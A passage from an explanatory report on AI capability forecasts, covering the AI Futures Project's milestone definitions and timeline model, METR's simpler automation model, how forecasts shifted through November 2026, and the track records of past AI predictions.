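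The last row, which the AI Futures Project cited in December 2025, comes from two forecasting websites. One of them, Metaculus, has separate questions for "weakly general" AI and full AGI. A weakly general system has to pass a set of tests on a computer, including a Turing test, an SAT maths paper and an old Atari game. Full AGI also has to assemble a complicated model car, so a shortage of good robots could delay it even if AI could do all office work. A combined date is hard to interpret when the questions behind it have such different requirements.

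People inside AI companies tend to expect faster progress. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. It is hard to know how much weight to give the company researchers' greater confidence, because they see unreleased systems but their workplaces also attract people who believe in rapid progress. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most advanced coding and research systems increasingly to themselves, which would widen the gap between what insiders and outsiders know.

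### The milestones in the AI Futures Model

Survey answers give a date without showing how people arrived at it. The AI Futures Project's model makes the reasoning explicit by simulating the feedback loop between AI and software research. Each forecaster chooses a range for every uncertain number, and the simulation runs many times with values drawn from those ranges. Some of the numbers come from data, and the rest are guesses.

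The AI Futures Project gives each milestone a more exact test than the short definitions used so far.

| Milestone | What the AI would have to do today | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Match the output of all the company's human coders working without AI | 5% of the company's |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Also match the research taste of a staff who are all as good as the best researcher | A further 1% for research taste |
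| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources | Half of US AI computing power for any tenth of those jobs |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Do those jobs so well that its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional | Not stated |

The model measures such leads in standard deviations. Suppose the best researcher at a company is 2.5 standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in 160 reaches. A Superintelligent AI Researcher must lead the best researcher by twice that much, or 5 standard deviations, which puts it 7.5 above the median. About one person in 30 trillion would reach that level.

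The test for TED-AI is easier than its name suggests. A TED-AI is supposed to be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but an AI could automate a job by doing it as well as an ordinary employee. A system could therefore pass the test and still be worse than the best lawyers and engineers.

The model simulates coding and research taste but not law, medicine or management, so it uses a rough assumption to convert research ability into general ability. This makes its dates for TED-AI and ASI less reliable than its dates for AC and SAR. If Narayanan is right that AI has to learn many jobs from real cases, the model puts TED-AI too soon after SAR.

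### Three ways to estimate when AC arrives

The model originally estimated the date of AC by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to the horizon the forecasters guessed an AC would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this method's weaknesses huge, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC or whether any finite horizon does. In August they added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

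They prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track the amount above 1 and assume it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median guesses in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028.

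Changing one guess at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Change to Kokotajlo's guesses | Months to AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4, the average in Anthropic's April staff survey | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months, as the staff surveys suggest | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32, the full model's middle value | 25 | September 2028 |

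The definition of AC now matters fairly little, since raising the requirement from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The main uncertainty is how much AI helps today. Researchers could in principle measure this, but the measurements available in August were poor. The lowest figure came from METR's troubled trial with developers, and the highest came from employees' own estimates.

The revenue method relates the leading AI developer's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and the forecasters guess how much a company would earn on reaching AC. Revenue is easy to measure, but it is a less direct sign of coding ability than uplift, and it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

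Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident, but he chose the inputs for all of them. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. The agreement would be stronger evidence if a different person had set the inputs for each method.

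### Estimating takeoff after AC

Once AI does the coding, a company's supply of computing power for experiments increasingly limits its research, so further gains in coding help less and less. In the model, the fastest takeoffs therefore depend on research taste, the ability to get more value from each experiment. In August, Lifland and Kokotajlo both guessed that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from an experiment as a median researcher does.

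A "taste-only singularity" occurs if better taste alone, without more chips or better coding, would make each doubling of research uplift take less time than the last. Whether it happens depends on how quickly taste improves as AI becomes more capable, how much that improvement speeds up research, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A software intelligence explosion depends on the same balance, except that the gains come from extra copies of the AI instead of better taste.

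With every input set to its middle value, the December 2025 model produced no taste-only singularity, because each doubling took 20 percent longer than the one before. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 70 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the tenth takes about 155 days in the December 2025 model and just over one day in the *AI 2027* model.

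The inputs are so uncertain that many simulations came out differently from the middle case.

| Result, with Lifland's inputs | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Successive doublings get faster from taste alone | 38% |
| They speed up at least as much as in the *AI 2027* model | 17% |
| AC to ASI in less than 1 year | 26% |
| AC to ASI in less than 3 years | 43% |

The share of simulations with accelerating doublings can differ from the share with a takeoff under a year. Doublings can accelerate and still take more than a year to reach ASI. A company can also reach ASI quickly without a taste-only singularity, because its computing power keeps growing in the simulations.

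Lifland raised the estimated chance of a takeoff in under one year to 30 percent, and in under three years to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. The second increase is large for an adjustment made by judgement, accounting for more than a quarter of the 60 percent.

In the simulations, takeoff also tends to be fast when AC arrives early, since whatever makes automation powerful before AC also makes it powerful afterwards. Kokotajlo is not sure this is right. If AC arrives later, companies will have far more computing power by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

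The August version added the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which slowed takeoff somewhat. To allow for other delays the simulation might miss, Halstead gave a 25 percent chance that takeoff would last at least six months, however fast the simulated takeoff was.

### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa objected that the AI Futures Model is too complicated, with 33 adjustable numbers, and too sensitive to one of them. That number describes how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, changing it could move the predicted date of AC from 2028 to 2049. Several growth curves fit the historical data about equally well, so the data can't show which value is right.

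Kwa's alternative, published in February 2026, has eight adjustable numbers and does not use time horizons. It tracks f, the share of AI research that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human work as before. The growth of software efficiency is then

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

Here S is software efficiency, L is human labour and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labour and computing power help, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. As software and computing power grow, f rises along an S-shaped curve, quickly in the middle and slowly towards the end.

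The steepness of that curve strongly affects the date. Under Kwa's assumptions, going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes between about 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Going from 50 to 99 percent takes about 1,000 times as much at the low end of that range and over 200 million times as much at the high end. Kwa starts with software improving fivefold and computing power growing 2.6-fold each year, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that pace continued, going from 50 to 99 percent would take less than three years at the low end and seven and a half at the high end.

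The model's median date for 99 percent automation is around 2032. Kwa chose cautious assumptions: AI never automates all of the work, the time horizon trend doesn't accelerate, and extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of human work on the others. Most simulations still produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

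Kwa's threshold of 99 percent automation differs from AC and SAR. A company might reach it and still be unable to dismiss its researchers, because people could be essential to the last 1 percent. The company might also have AC earlier, since AC concerns only coding. The model doesn't treat research taste separately, so Kwa uses it to forecast when research becomes automated, not how fast AI improves afterwards. Kwa calls the inputs educated guesses and spent only about 15 hours on the exercise. The result is useful mainly because a much simpler calculation that omits the most disputed number still gives a date in the early 2030s.

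### How the AI Futures forecasts moved

Since *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the AI Futures forecasters have published their dates repeatedly and changed the threshold in their headline forecast twice.

| Date of forecast | Threshold | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
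| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The December delay came mostly from improvements to the forecasting model, not from disappointing AI progress. With Lifland's middle values, the new model put the superhuman coder about five years later than the old one. About two of those years came from a smaller estimated effect of AI on research before full automation. The old model had wrongly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated the help from earlier AIs. Slower projected growth in staff and computing power added another year, the limits on experiments a fourth, and various revised estimates the last.

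In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier because coding agents had improved faster than expected. After new METR results, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one. This second change was a new guess about where the threshold was, rather than a measurement of faster progress.

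The changes in August were small, and the three forecasters still disagreed mainly about how late AC might be.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of AC by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters also clarified in August that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They had been inconsistent about this before, so some of their earlier dates may have allowed for government intervention.

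The November change was much larger. Lifland and colleagues came to expect SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had the earliest dates in the group, and he gave SAR a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland had not expected AC until 2030, and a SAR must also be an AC.

The biggest cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implied that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November.

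In August, Kokotajlo had put coding uplift at 2. Cotra roughly estimated from METR's findings that Anthropic's researchers were working about ten times as fast. If coding uplift were also 10, its excess over 1 would only have to grow from 9 to 19 to reach AC, which would take about five months at Kokotajlo's doubling time.

Lifland and colleagues calculated new dates for SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
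|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

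The last method deserves the most caution. If fewer than 4 percent of the simulations predicted what happened, the model probably had a flaw. Keeping only the matching simulations corrects for wrong inputs but not for wrong equations. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw but could not reach a strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates were later.

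The other methods avoid that problem, but they are not independent of one another, because they rely heavily on recent data from one company. METR's range for the overall speed-up was also wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. If 80 percent of the increase is due to AI, the speed-up from AI alone could be from 1.24 to 2.6 times. The low end is close to the figure for May and would hardly justify moving the forecast by years.

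### Reactions to the November forecast

Lifland and colleagues also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings are no evidence for this estimate, because they concern the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually doubt, for reasons like Narayanan's, that a SAR would soon lead to a TED-AI. METR did not study that step, and the AI Futures Model covers it only with its rough conversion.

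This is a strong objection to the TED-AI forecast, but it does not affect the SAR forecast. Tadepalli also argues that more computing power for experiments probably caused some of Anthropic's acceleration. METR had ruled out a different explanation, faster growth in *training* compute. If Tadepalli is right, AI's contribution was below 1.7 and SAR is further away than the November calculations suggest.

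Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless people slowed development down. Mowshowitz worries that some forecasters are now overreacting but thinks much of the change was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. Dwarkesh Patel, who had stressed AI's inability to learn on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

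Some evidence suggests that forecasters change their minds together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) reports that Benjamin Todd was the only forecaster it tracked who moved to an earlier AGI date during 2025, but that everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. If forecasters were using all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next change. A long run of changes in one direction suggests that they adjust too slowly, though they may have been reacting to the same news.

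### Track records

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress in AI capabilities. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

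Todd's own forecasts had the same fault. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd had expected progress to slow partway back to its pre-2024 pace, but the faster trend continued.

Results also nearly caught up with the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel while its survey was still open. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

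The least accurate forecast was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in a December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Grace and colleagues had found in 2023 that researchers expected this task to take longer than any of the other 38 in the survey, including installing the wiring in a new house. So the researchers were wrong about the order in which AI would gain abilities as well as the dates.

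*AI 2027* has done better than most forecasts, though events have moved more slowly than it predicted. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that rate, the takeoff it placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent. The scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It also set too early a date for China to bring its AI companies together in a single national effort.

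In August, AI's speed-up of research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues judged that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Research can't have changed that much in three months, so at least one of these estimates was badly wrong. The newest forecasts depend most on this speed-up.

Some well-known predictions have been much too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four misses were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, that AI would become smarter than any human during 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that same year. The site selects the most prominent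 predictions, so its results are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

The two sets of errors concern different kinds of threshold. The forecasts that proved too slow were mostly about maths, coding tests and revenue. Three of the four failed predictions on the ledger were about whole jobs or intelligence in general. The fourth was about code, and Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code by June 2026. Past errors are therefore a reason to expect AC somewhat sooner than most surveys imply, but they give much less reason to expect TED-AI sooner by the same amount.
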